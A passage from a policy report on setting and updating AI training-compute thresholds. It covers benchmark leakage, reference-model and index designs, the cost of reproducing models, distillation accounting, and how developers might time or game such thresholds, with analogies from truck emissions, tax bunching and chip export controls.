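Even a small leak of test questions can make a weaker model appear to match M. Suppose M scores 50 percent and a rival would score 45 percent on questions it had never seen. If the rival has memorised a tenth of the questions, it will score 50.5 percent. On a test with the same slope as WinoGrande, closing the true gap would take about 3.3 times as much compute, so the leak would look like a year of progress at the usual historical rate.

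Hobbhahn and colleagues want benchmarks to be public so that developers can assess their own models, but this makes leaks more likely. They would prohibit training on test questions, and expect statistical checks or whistleblowers to reveal violations. They also suggest that the authority keep some questions secret. Public tests are less necessary for a reference-model threshold, because developers don't have to test anything to know whether they are above it. The regulator can keep the questions secret and run the tests itself, although it still has to send them to a company's servers to test a model whose weights it doesn't hold.

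### Prompts, tools and thinking time

A score also depends on how the tester runs the model. Singh took a fixed set of answers from one model on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and changed only the filter that extracts the final answer from the text. Accuracy went from 23.2 to 56.6 percent.

Hobbhahn and colleagues ran into the same kind of problem. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, ranks 31st of 33 in their table because it kept running out of tokens before it gave an answer. It scores 139.7 on the ECI, about 11 points above GPT-4o. They present the table as a proof of concept and acknowledge the failure, but a regulator that made the same mistake would miss a model that clearly matches the reference and leave the threshold too high.

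They therefore want the authority to specify the procedure exactly. For the question-and-answer benchmarks, the prompt would contain no worked examples and the model could reason step by step. The tester would fix the randomness in the model's answers and, on most of these benchmarks, average three runs. For agentic tests, each model would have a command line, a Python tool and an editing tool. They would update these settings as practice changes, which creates a problem for a fixed reference.

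If the regulator tests M with the tools of 2027 and a rival with the better tools of 2029, part of the rival's score comes from the better tools. This part could be large, since Heim and Koessler's figure for improvements after the main training run is equivalent to 5 to 20 times as much training compute. Whether to count it depends on the purpose of the law. If legislators worry about what someone could do with a model in 2029, they should count it, because a criminal will use the tools of 2029. But then the threshold falls even if training methods haven't improved, and the rival may need far more computation for every answer than M did.

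It is more workable to freeze the tools, the number of attempts and the computation allowed per question for both models, because different testers can then repeat the comparison and get the same result. The limit on computation should be generous, so that no model fails just because it runs out of tokens. But the frozen settings will gradually understate what people can do with newer models, and the threshold will then be somewhat too high.

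### When the reference model changes or disappears

Companies update their models without changing the name and withdraw old versions when they have better ones. On the ECI, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 126.2 and the June 2023 version scores 121.9. Taken at face value, that gap corresponds to about three times as much training compute, though the intervals overlap and the true gap may be smaller. A law that named "GPT-4" would let the regulator pick either version. By contrast, the three versions of GPT-4o in Epoch AI's data are within 0.6 points of each other.

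Another JRC study, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), covers the related question of when a modified model counts as a new one under the EU Act. It describes two ways to measure how much a model's behaviour has changed.

The first uses capability profiles. The tester estimates the model's level in four broad areas, such as quantitative and logical reasoning, before and after the change, and sums the absolute differences. If a model improves by one level in two areas and drops one level in a third, the distance is 3. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this sum to the largest single difference because successive changes in the same direction add up.

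The second compares answers question by question. A measure called CAPA takes the observed agreement between the two versions and removes the part that one would expect by chance:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose both versions get 80 percent of a four-option test right and give the same answer to 90 percent of the questions. Independent models with that accuracy would agree on about 65 percent, so CAPA is about 0.71, where 1 would mean complete agreement. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider profiles better suited to general-purpose models, because the result depends less on the choice of benchmarks. They also list indicators that take less work to measure, such as the compute or data that went into the change, but call for experiments to test how well these predict changes in behaviour. They leave the numerical limits for both methods to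 policymakers.

Neither measure would work unchanged as a test of whether a rival matches M. The profile distance doesn't distinguish a better model from a worse one, and CAPA falls if a rival makes different mistakes from M, even when their capabilities are the same. Both measures are more useful for checking whether an update has changed M, but a regulator can avoid the need for that check by keeping one version of M permanently.

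To test whether another model matches the reference, the law has to identify the reference model's exact weights, and the regulator or somebody it trusts has to store a working copy and the software needed to run it. Storing a secret commercial model is a serious responsibility because the copy would be a target for theft. An open-weight reference would be safer because anyone can already download it, though legislators may not find one with the capability they have in mind.

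The regulator also has to freeze the test questions, the program that scores the answers, the inference budget and the weights in the composite score. If it recalculated the composite whenever new models came out, as Epoch AI does with the ECI, the gap between M and an old rival could change even if neither model had changed. But the ECI keeps the scores of its two anchor models fixed, and a law could do the same with M's score.

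The stored copy of M is most useful when something else fails, such as when a test leaks. The regulator can then write new questions and give them to M and its rivals on the same day. Without the copy, it would have only M's old scores on questions the rivals may already have seen.

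## Reference-model thresholds: estimating the compute needed to reproduce the model

Once a regulator has decided which models match the reference model M, it still has to work out how much compute a match takes today. The threshold is then

T = k × C

The threshold is k × C, where C is the estimated compute, in FLOP, needed to reproduce the reference model and k is a safety factor that legislators choose. If C is 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and k is 0.5, the threshold is 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

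A k below 1 makes sense if the estimate tends to be too high or goes out of date between updates. Suppose the regulator updates C once a year and the compute needed falls threefold between updates. With k = 1, the threshold is correct at the start of the year and three times too high by the end, while with k = 0.58 it goes from 1.7 times too low to 1.7 times too high. The law would have to apply k only from the first update, or the threshold would start at 5.8 × 10^25 instead of 10^26.

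### Four ways to estimate C

The most direct way to estimate the compute needed to reproduce M is for the regulator to keep a list of published models that match it, calculate the training compute of each and take the lowest figure. For 23 models, Erben and colleagues found that the chip-based and parameter-based calculations differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They recommend the geometric mean of the two, which would typically be within about 20 percent of either.

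The definition of an operation can matter much more than the choice of calculation. BitNet models replace most multiplications with simple binary steps. Using energy consumption as a guide, Erben and colleagues estimate that this could reduce the count for training from six operations per parameter and token to 0.16. If a BitNet model needed the least compute to match M, C could fall by a factor of almost 40 on this count, and the threshold would cover ordinary models far weaker than M.

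Published models rarely match M's score exactly, so the regulator will usually have to adjust their compute. At about 9 ECI points for each tenfold increase in compute, a model that was trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and scores 2 points below M would have needed about 1.7 times as much compute to match it, or 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A model that was trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and scores 3 points above M could have matched it with about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

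The regulator could also train a matching model itself, and C would be the compute of that run.

Scaling laws offer a cheaper route, which Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, suggested for efficiency gains that are too expensive to observe directly. The regulator trains a series of small models with the best methods it knows, fits the curve L = a × C^b + c to their prediction errors, and solves it for M's error:

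C = ((L_M − c) / a)^(1/b)

Suppose the largest of the small runs used 10^23 FLOP, and M's removable error, L_M − c, is 63 percent of that run's. If b is −0.1, reaching M's level takes about 100 times as much compute, or 10^25 FLOP. If b is −0.09, it takes about 170 times as much. A 10 percent mistake in the exponent therefore changes the threshold by a factor of 1.7.

Methods that work in small runs may also fail in large ones. Andrej Karpathy, who publishes small open-source training programs, concluded in *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (2026) that "small-scale tuning doesn't transfer", although many of the ideas he tested on small models did transfer. If some of the regulator's methods stop helping at larger sizes, its extrapolated C will be too low. If they help more at larger sizes, as Gundlach and colleagues found for transformers, C will be too high.

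Finally, the regulator can divide M's original compute by an estimate of algorithmic progress since M was trained. But this turns the design back into a re-estimated index, because the reference model would supply only the starting number and the measured rate of progress would determine every later change.

A published match or a successful reproduction shows that a certain amount of compute is enough, so the regulator can use whichever figure is lower. Extrapolation and division don't show this, and can give a figure too low for anyone to build the model.

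### What a test reproduction would cost

Chip rental prices give a rough estimate of the cost of compute. Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), a small open-source program for training language models, puts an Nvidia H100 at about $3 an hour. At 40 percent of its peak speed, one chip performs 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP an hour. The table also gives the cost at 60 and 20 percent.

| Size of run (FLOP) | H100-hours at 40 percent | Cost at 40 percent | Cost at 60 to 20 percent |
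|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.7 million | $2.1 million | $1.4 million to $4.2 million |
| 10^25 | 6.9 million | $21 million | $14 million to $42 million |
| 10^26 | 69 million | $210 million | $140 million to $420 million |

These prices are about twice MIRI's. They are for a single successful run and leave out staff, data and failed attempts.

The regulator's first attempt to reproduce M might well fall short. If a run of 10^25 FLOP produced a model 3 ECI points below M, the regulator could estimate that about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP would have been enough, but that would be an extrapolation unless it paid for another run. Even a successful run would probably use more compute than the best developer needs, because the regulator's engineers wouldn't know the leading developers' secret methods.

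Successfully reproducing M would also create a security risk if legislators chose M because of a dangerous capability. The regulator would then have another model with that capability and would have to protect it from theft.

The cost should fall along with the compute needed. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, a reproduction would cost about $23 million in January 2029, and a well-funded agency could probably afford one a year. Before then, the agency would have to rely mainly on published models.

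### What people have reproduced so far

The clearest record in FLOP is for image recognition. Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, took open-source versions of networks developed after AlexNet, a 2012 neural network, and trained each one until it was as accurate as their own AlexNet. That meant reaching 79.1 percent on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, where an answer counted as right if the correct label was among the network's top five guesses. They calculated training compute by multiplying the FLOP per image by the number of images and the number of passes through the data. By 2019, the most efficient network needed 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet to reach that accuracy, so the compute required had halved every 16 months, or fallen by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

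This result depends on details that a regulator would also have to settle. AlexNet had reached 78.8 percent accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if training had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed how the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the model, falls during training. This often made the later networks look two to four times more efficient, with little effect on their final accuracy.

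The cost of training a model to a given accuracy can fall much more than the compute required. Hernandez and Brown measured a 10-fold fall in the FLOP needed to match ResNet-50, a stronger image model. Entrants in DawnBench, a public competition, cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. That drop reflects better algorithms, but also faster chips, cheaper cloud computing and better use of each chip.

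The same gap appears for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. According to Karpathy, OpenAI trained the largest version on 32 of Google's TPU v3 units for 168 hours, at a cost of about $43,000. In January 2026 Karpathy trained a model that beat its average score on 22 benchmarks, using eight H100s for about three hours, for $73. The dollar cost fell about 600-fold.

The fall in FLOP is much smaller and harder to establish, because OpenAI never said how many times GPT-2 went through its training data. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) assumes 10 passes, an Epoch AI estimate assumes 20, and other papers give 12 or 100. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, 10 passes come to about 9.6 × 10^20 FLOP and 20 passes to 1.9 × 10^21. A hundred passes would take 9.6 × 10^21 FLOP, which exceeds what 32 TPUs could have performed in a week at full speed.

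A copy of the nanochat documentation hosted by Mintlify gives 4.33 × 10^19 FLOP for Karpathy's January run. The compute needed therefore fell by a factor of about 22 if OpenAI used 10 passes, or 44 if it used 20. A regulator that applied the 600-fold fall in cost to a FLOP threshold would set it 14 to 27 times too low.

Volunteers have also competed since 2024 to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100s. The model must reach the prediction error of Karpathy's 2024 reproduction of the smallest GPT-2. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records from 36 contributors. These contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.43 minutes in March 2026, a factor of 31. In June, Wang (2026) reported on social media that the record had fallen to 77.34 seconds, or 1.29 minutes.

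The contest measures time, so Gundlach used AI tools to estimate the FLOP of each record. Almost all of the gain came from using fewer operations, and only a factor of 1.1 came from running them faster. These estimates are less reliable than the count for Karpathy's run because the official records don't include FLOP.

| Capability reproduced | Date of reproduction | Change in FLOP | Change in money or time |
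|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2019 | 44-fold fall, measured | not given |
| ResNet-50 | by 2020 | 10-fold fall, measured | $2,323 to $12.60 |
| GPT-2, largest version | 2024 | about 3-fold fall, estimated | about $43,000 to $672 |
| GPT-2, largest version | January 2026 | 22- to 44-fold fall, original estimated | about $43,000 to $73 |
| GPT-2, largest version | March 2026 | not given | about $43,000 to $48 |
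| Small GPT-2, from 2024 baseline | March 2026 | estimated afterwards | 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes |

GPT-4 is closer to the models that legislators worry about, but OpenAI kept its training compute secret. Erben and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI used about 25,000 A100s. If it trained for two to four months at 20 to 60 percent of peak speed, the total was between 8 × 10^24 and 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 scores higher than the first GPT-4 on the ECI, and Scher's data give 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for its successor, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Matching GPT-4 therefore takes at most a half to a thirteenth of the original compute, depending on how much GPT-4 used. DeepSeek was trying to build the best model it could, so a developer who wanted only to match GPT-4 could probably do so with much less compute.

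### Why the threshold tends to be too high

If a developer reports matching M with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and both the figure and the match are correct, the minimum compute needed to reproduce M is no higher than that. It could easily be lower, because someone else may have a better method and keep it secret, or nobody may have tried to match M with as little compute as possible.

The training contest gives an idea of how large the gap can be. METR traced each gain in the 31-fold speed-up to its origin. Ideas taken directly from existing papers and software account for a factor of 6.7, ideas adapted from earlier work for another 3.0, and ideas the contributors invented for only 1.6. Much of what they needed was already public, so a skilled team could have beaten the 45-minute starting time by a wide margin. The starting program was deliberately simple, though, and commercial developers have more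 reason to look for savings.

In a July study, METR (2026) interviewed two frequent contributors and estimated that each further 1 percent cut in training time takes about 16 hours of work, worth around $2,500. At that rate, halving the training time would cost about $170,000 in labour. For large models, a developer might also have to spend millions of dollars on compute before learning whether an improvement works.

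C leaves out this search. According to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), AI agents made about 10,000 runs, using about 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips, to cut one record from 2,990 training steps to 2,930. The compute needed to reproduce the result would include only the final run, and Erben and colleagues would also exclude discarded experiments from a model's compute. This is reasonable once a method is public, because the next developer can copy it without repeating the search.

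### Why the threshold moves in jumps

The threshold changes only when someone matches the reference model with less compute. For AlexNet, the largest recorded reduction in compute was 4.3-fold in 2014 and stayed there until 2017, when it reached 11-fold and then 21-fold. It rose to 25-fold in 2018 and 44-fold in 2019. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP that followed these steps would have dropped to 2.3 × 10^25 in one step, stayed there for about three years, and then dropped to 9 × 10^24 and 4.8 × 10^24 within the same year.

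Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time implies a roughly 10-fold gain by early 2017. The threshold would then have been two to three times too high just before the next drop. The language-model contest has had similar pauses. Its record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, then fell by 20 percent in three months, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*.

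The adjustment for near misses would smooth out some of the jumps, because a regulator could use a model trained with little compute that is slightly weaker than M, without waiting for one that fully matches it. Setting a lower k would correct the average error but leave the jumps as they are.

### Learning from another model's outputs

Distillation can greatly lower C. Suppose the least compute any developer has used to match M without distillation is 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Another developer then matches M with a student model trained with only 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The student's teacher has ten times as many active parameters and took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

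Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, and training takes about six. If the teacher processed all of the student's training text, running it took 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times as much as the student's own training. C depends on how much of the teacher's compute the law counts.

| What the law counts | C (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| The student's own training | 2.0 × 10^24 |
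| Also running the teacher on a tenth of the text | 2.7 × 10^24 |
| Also running the teacher on all of the text | 8.7 × 10^24 |
| Also training the teacher | 5.9 × 10^25 |

Erben and colleagues would count the compute used to run a teacher model if its outputs depend on the student's current state, but not the compute used to train the teacher. They would also leave out the compute used to generate ready-made synthetic data, because a developer can reuse that data for other models. The EU Act's recital does count this compute. If a student learned from a fixed collection of the teacher's answers, its C would be 2.0 × 10^24 under their rule but could be 8.7 × 10^24 under the recital.

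The regulator has to count the same things for C as developers count for their own models. If C included the teacher's 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP but developers reported only their own training, the threshold would be 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP and the student's developer would report 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP, so the law would not cover the model used to set the threshold.

Counting the teacher's training fails when the teacher is M itself, although it seems the most complete approach. The student's total would always exceed M's own 10^26 FLOP, so distillation from M could never lower the threshold, however many developers used it. This approach would also count the teacher's training again for every student.

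If the law doesn't count the teacher's compute at all, it has the opposite problem. A threshold of 2 × 10^24 FLOP would cover every model trained without a teacher on 2 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and none of these could match M. A threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, based on models trained without a teacher, would be far too high to cover the student. Two thresholds would probably work better, with the lower one for models that learned mainly from a stronger model's outputs.

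This would require developers to disclose how they made their training data, and regulators would find those disclosures hard to check. Erben and colleagues point out that an auditor can't easily tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text or which model produced it. If the teacher runs on another company's servers, the student's developer may not know how much compute the teacher used.

Help from other models can also improve a model without adding much compute. The research institute AllenAI used another model's ratings to teach Tülu 405B, a version of Llama 3.1 405B, which answers users prefer. Erben and colleagues estimate that this step took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute used in the original training, and raised the model's average score from 58.2 to 61.2.

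The same question arises when a developer reuses existing weights. If a developer combines ten models of 10^25 FLOP each into one, the total is 10^26 FLOP if the law counts all ten and 10^25 if it counts only the largest. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest by default, but acknowledge that developers might exploit this.

### Compute spent when the model is used

Reasoning models can reach a higher score with the same training if they use more tokens per answer. Suppose matching M takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP of training when models may use 10,000 tokens per answer, and 6 × 10^25 FLOP when they may use only 1,000. The regulator's choice of token limit for its test then changes C by a factor of 3.

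The law could instead add the compute for the answers to C, but this would barely change C. A model with 10^11 active parameters needs about 2 × 10^15 FLOP for an answer of 10,000 tokens. A million such answers take 2 × 10^21 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The two would be equal only after ten billion answers, and no one knows before training how many answers people will request. It is simpler to publish C with the token limit the regulator used.

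Running the model during training can account for most of the training compute. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and only 10^11 to learn from it. Erben and colleagues would count both. If a reasoning model learns from its own answers in a similar way, C has to include the compute used to write them, or the threshold could end up far too low.

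### An early sketch: efficiency-adjustable thresholds

A 2024 forum post about Executive Order 14110 proposed something close to a reference-model threshold. It suggested making the threshold of 10^26 operations "efficiency-adjustable", so that companies with better algorithms couldn't avoid it by using less compute. Regulators would choose a capability level that worries them and estimate how much compute the usual methods need to reach it. If the estimate were 10^26 operations, a company would have to report a model if it used more than that, or if it reached an equivalent capability with less compute through better methods.

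The proposal keeps the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and adjusts each developer's compute count for the efficiency of its methods. Suppose a company's methods are four times as efficient as the usual ones. A run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP then counts as 1.2 × 10^26, and the company has to report it. A company using the usual methods with the same compute doesn't have to report. Unlike a single falling threshold, this avoids covering weak models just because another developer has found a better method.

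The drawback is that the regulator has to know before training how efficient each developer's methods are. Heim and Koessler judge that effective compute, which adjusts training compute for the efficiency of a model's methods, is a better proxy for risk than the raw count but much harder to measure. A single threshold requires less of developers, who only have to count operations.

The post gave no formula, test of equivalence or method for estimating the baseline. It acknowledged that regulators would have to revise the baseline as better methods became standard. One reply argued that complicated rules are harder to enforce and that a reporting law only needs to cover the most powerful models of the day.

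### Predictability and accuracy

A developer planning a run a year ahead can't know whether someone will publish a model that matches M with less compute in the meantime. Suppose the threshold is 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in January 2028, and a developer plans a run of 10^25 FLOP for January 2029. If a rival matches M with 8 × 10^24 FLOP in October 2028, the planned run will be above the threshold after the next update. The developer may see warning signs, such as low-compute models whose scores are getting close to M's. Fixed update dates and a limit on each cut would help, as they would for an index. Even so, this design is the least predictable of the three, because a single model can move the threshold.

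A reference-model threshold is potentially more accurate than the other two methods. A preset schedule depends on a guess about the rate of progress, and an index needs data on hundreds of models to estimate it. A reference-model threshold needs only one well-documented model that matches the reference model using little compute. Its errors don't accumulate, because each new match replaces the old estimate. A threshold that is three times too high in the first year could be too high by the same factor in the fifth, and a suitable k could remove much of that error.

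If the threshold depends on a single matching model, a mistake in that model's compute or test scores makes the threshold wrong too. The regulator could require two independent matches and use the one with the second-lowest compute. On the AlexNet record, this would have given a 25-fold fall in 2019 instead of a 44-fold one, making the threshold about 1.8 times higher. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for protection against one wrong figure.

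The design also depends on developers continuing to build models near M's level. For the largest GPT-2, Gundlach's comparison has no entries between the original in 2019 and Karpathy's $672 reproduction in 2024. A threshold based on that record would have stayed the same for five years. Companies now have commercial reasons to make small models as capable as possible, so gaps that long are less likely. But if they stop publishing the training compute of those models, the regulator will have to fall back on its own reproductions.

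## How developers could time and game each design

Developers can respond to a falling threshold in three ways that legislators wouldn't want. They can start a training run before the next cut so that the higher threshold still applies, keep a run slightly below the threshold, or influence the threshold itself by lobbying legislators or controlling the evidence that a regulator needs. Much of this is legal, and some of it is ordinary planning, but it can keep a regulator from learning about models that legislators meant the law to cover.

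Under all three designs, developers can start a training run before the threshold falls or keep its compute just below the threshold. With a re-estimated index or a reference model, they can also bias the threshold by influencing the evidence used to set it. A preset schedule prevents this because it uses no evidence after the law passes.

### Starting a run before the cut

Suppose a preset schedule lowers the threshold once a year, at a rate equivalent to halving every 8 months, and the threshold in force on the day a run starts applies to that run. A developer plans a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for 1 February 2029, when the threshold will be 1.25 × 10^25 and the law would cover the model. If the developer starts on 31 December 2028 instead, the threshold is still 3.5 × 10^25 and the law doesn't cover it. The developer loses little by starting early. If algorithms improve threefold a year, using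 methods that are a month older is like losing 9 percent of the run's compute. But the regulator misses a model trained with 1.8 times the compute that the worrying capability requires at that time.

Truck buyers in the United States have had a similar opportunity. EPA sets tighter pollution limits for new heavy trucks years before they apply, so a haulage company can avoid the more expensive engines by buying early. In *Anticipation and environmental regulation*, Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2018) compared actual monthly sales around the 2007 limits with the sales they would have expected given the economy, the oil price and the season. Companies bought 31,164 more trucks than expected before the limits applied, and sales fell by a similar amount afterwards. Over those trucks' lifetimes, the early purchases did up to $118 million in environmental damage.

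Other estimates differ widely. Lam and Bausell (2007) found that manufacturers built 20 to 23 percent more heavy trucks in the six months before an earlier set of limits, which EPA had brought forward. NADA, the US vehicle dealers' association, cites a survey by the consultancy NERA that found 104,077 early purchases before the 2007 limits, more than three times the academic estimate. ERM (2022), another consultancy, compared heavy trucks with cars and light trucks and found no effect on jobs in truck manufacturing. *New Analysis Shows Truck Manufacturers' Scare Tactic Just a Bunch of Hot Air* (Cooke, 2022) attributes the fall in sales after 2006 mainly to the approaching recession. Groups with an interest in the answer funded both consultancies' work. Cooke notes that the industry funded NERA's, while Cooke's own employer, the Union of Concerned Scientists, commissioned ERM's with two other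 environmental groups. The academic estimate is probably the most reliable, which would mean that some early buying happened, but less than the dealers claimed.

In a research brief on their study, Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins suggest phasing in new standards, because a sudden jump in price makes early purchases worthwhile. Legislators can likewise make the steps in a compute schedule smaller. If the threshold fell every month, the developer in the example would have to start by 31 July 2028, six months early, and would give up progress worth about 40 percent of the run's compute. Few developers would do that to avoid a notification and some tests. The drawback is that the table would be longer, and a delay of a few weeks could change which threshold applies.

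Short notice also discourages early starts, but it is harder on honest developers. If the body running an index announced each new number on the day it took effect, nobody could start a run between the announcement and the cut. But everyone would still know that the number falls each January, and developers who plan up to a year and a half ahead would lose the few weeks of warning they have.

A law could also use the day training ends. The developer in the example would then have to finish a six-month run by 31 December 2028, which means starting seven months early instead of one. But a short delay could push an honest developer's model over the threshold, and under an index nobody would know the final threshold when the run began, so the start of training is the better date. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 used that date for its cost test, according to Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues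 in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. The final text covered a model only if its training compute cost more than $100 million at the start of training.

The law then has to define the start. Erben and colleagues say developers make their final commitment of chips and money between a few days and two weeks before training, and that commitment would work well as the marker for a single large run. They also think developers could be moving towards updating their models continuously, so compute builds up without a clear beginning or end. For those models, they would tie notification to the day the developer commits to a plan that will exceed the threshold within a set period.

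### Staying just below the number

Firms tend to cluster just below cut-offs that bring closer oversight. Spain's tax authority has a special unit for companies with more than €6 million in annual revenue. Tax rates and procedures are the same on both sides of the cut-off, but the unit has more auditors per company. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015), in *Under the Radar*, examined company accounts from 1995 to 2007 and found a cluster of companies reporting slightly less than €6 million. They estimate that the cut-off lowered reported revenue by €94,000 on average, or 1.6 percent. Among companies that responded to it, the reduction was between 4.6 and 8.7 percent.

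Some of these companies had probably misreported. Those just below the line reported spending a larger share of revenue on materials and a smaller share on wages than those just above it, which fits companies that hid sales or exaggerated their purchases. If they had simply produced less, both shares would have been smaller. A regulator that relies on developers' own FLOP counts would face the same problem, because a developer below the line may have used less compute or only reported using less.

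*VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching* (Liu, Lockwood and colleagues, 2021) uses tax records to show that British businesses cluster just below the turnover at which they must register for value-added tax. Yet about 44 percent of the firms below that threshold register anyway, according to Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation's *Efficiency and welfare costs of VAT; evidence from VAT notches*. Firms that buy a lot from suppliers or sell mostly to other businesses are more likely to do so. AI developers that sell to banks or governments might likewise accept tests that the law doesn't require, if their customers value the results.

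A developer slightly above the threshold can train with less compute and get under it without losing much capability. If a tenfold increase in compute adds about 9 ECI points, shrinking a run from 2 × 10^25 to just under 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP loses less than 2 points. Cutting a run from 10^27 FLOP to the same level would lose about 17. Pistillo and colleagues' argument that a threshold is hard to circumvent, because developers can't easily use less compute without losing capability, therefore holds for the largest companies but not for developers slightly above the threshold.

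How much it matters that developers can train models just below the threshold depends on how accurate the threshold is. If it equals the compute currently needed to reach the worrying capability, a model just below it lacks that capability, and its developer has done what the law allows. If it is too high, developers can use it to judge how strong a model they can build without oversight.

A regulator can't easily tell this behaviour from ordinary cost-cutting. Hyperdimensional's 2024 essay *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* points out that laws often use a company's size as a trigger. Companies want to grow, but they already want to reduce what they spend on compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch's explanation didn't involve regulation. It said that further training of a smaller model gave OpenAI a better return, and that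 the company was in a hurry to release. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez could detect clustering because their data covered more than 80 percent of registered businesses near the threshold they studied. With only a few dozen models near a compute threshold, the same method would have almost no statistical power.

### Chips designed around an export limit

US export controls on AI chips resemble a compute threshold more closely than any tax rule does, because engineers designed products around them. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips to China based on a chip's total performance and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia then legally developed versions for the Chinese market that stayed within the limits, mainly by reducing the data-exchange speed. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Bureau of Industry and Security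 (BIS), which runs the controls, believed that such chips could be "nearly comparable" to the restricted ones for training AI models.

BIS rewrote the rule in October 2023. It dropped the data-exchange test, kept the performance limit and added a limit on performance density, which BIS said was meant to prevent future workarounds. According to Export Compliance Daily, officials said the density limit would cover the A800 and H800, the two chips Nvidia built to comply with the earlier rule. The new limits took effect on 17 November, a month after publication, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2023).

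Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned in December 2023 that if Nvidia redesigned a chip to get around an export limit, she would control it "the very next day" (Fortune, 2023). The Economist's *Picking losers* called this bombastic, because her department had taken a full year to close the previous gap and Nvidia had already started on another, slightly weaker chip. The power to revise a limit doesn't help much if officials take a year to use it. If a compute threshold needs to fall sixfold each year, a year's delay would leave it six times too high.

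The episode also supports using few measures. With two limits, Nvidia could give up the kind of performance that mattered less for training and keep the rest. A compute threshold is a single number, but the rules on what counts towards it, such as a teacher model's compute or the simple binary steps in BitNet models, give developers similar choices. A developer near the line will prefer the methods that count least. Regulators can reduce this by making it the default to count everything that updates the model's parameters, as Erben and colleagues recommend, but they then have to revise their guidance whenever training methods change.

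### Who wants a lower number

Developers who dislike a preset schedule have to persuade the legislature to change it, and they won't all ask for the same thing. A company that trains with 10^27 FLOP in 2029 is covered whether the threshold is 10^26 or 1.25 × 10^25. It already employs people to run the tests and write the reports, so a lower threshold may cost it little and will put smaller rivals under the same duties. A startup planning a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP would be covered only at the lower threshold, so it wants the threshold to stay high. Governments also take sides, as France and Germany did over the EU threshold.

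The large company also has reasons to oppose a cut. It trains small models too, and each one above the threshold adds to its work. It may also sell computing services to the startups that a cut would burden. Still, a regulator can't assume that the industry's evidence will always favour a high threshold. Companies' conflicting interests give the regulator some protection, because a company that wants a high threshold has rivals with the knowledge and motive to contradict it. If the legislature sets a fixed date for amendments, every company can prepare its case for the same hearing, but the legislature has to wait for that date to correct even an obvious mistake.

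### Biasing an index

Suppose a yearly index stands at 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 2028, and the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold by the next measurement. The threshold for 2029 should then be 1.5 × 10^25. If developers withhold their most efficient models and the body measures only a twofold fall, the threshold will be 2.2 × 10^25, and a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP will stay below it. With a fixed base, the body can correct the threshold when the missing results come out, so withholding models delays the full drop but doesn't prevent it permanently.

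If developers kept their most efficient models secret and the body had to rely on the most capable ones, the threshold would be about 1.5 times too high after one year, based on the difference Ho, Denain and colleagues found between the two groups.

Developers already withhold much of this information for other reasons, such as keeping it from competitors, and the yearly transparency index showed that disclosure fell in 2025. Erben and colleagues noted the same year that, among the companies with reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it allocated compute. An index based on public data would therefore tend to be too high even if no one tried to influence it.

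A reporting duty is the obvious remedy, and EU law already includes part of one. The AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose models, including models far below the threshold, to document their training compute and give the documentation to the authorities on request. A European index could use these files. But if the body calculated *g* from confidential figures, outsiders couldn't repeat the calculation, and companies would have stronger grounds to contest it.

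A company that wants a lower threshold could disclose selectively, revealing one remarkably efficient small model and leaving out its ordinary ones. Erben and colleagues describe a similar risk where officials assess thresholds continuously. A provider could disclose capabilities that it never intends to deploy, prompting a change that hurts its competitors. To make selective disclosure harder, the body could ask each company for all its runs above a certain size, but this would mean more paperwork.

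Developers could also dispute the method. Ho, Denain and colleagues' annual factor could be 4.5 or 12 depending on which family of Llama models they used, so after a year the threshold would be either 2.2 × 10^25 or 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A startup could argue for the first and an established company for the second, and each could cite the same paper. Legislators can reduce these arguments by fixing the method for, say, three years and hearing objections only at the end. But if the method turns out to be wrong, the body must keep using it until then.

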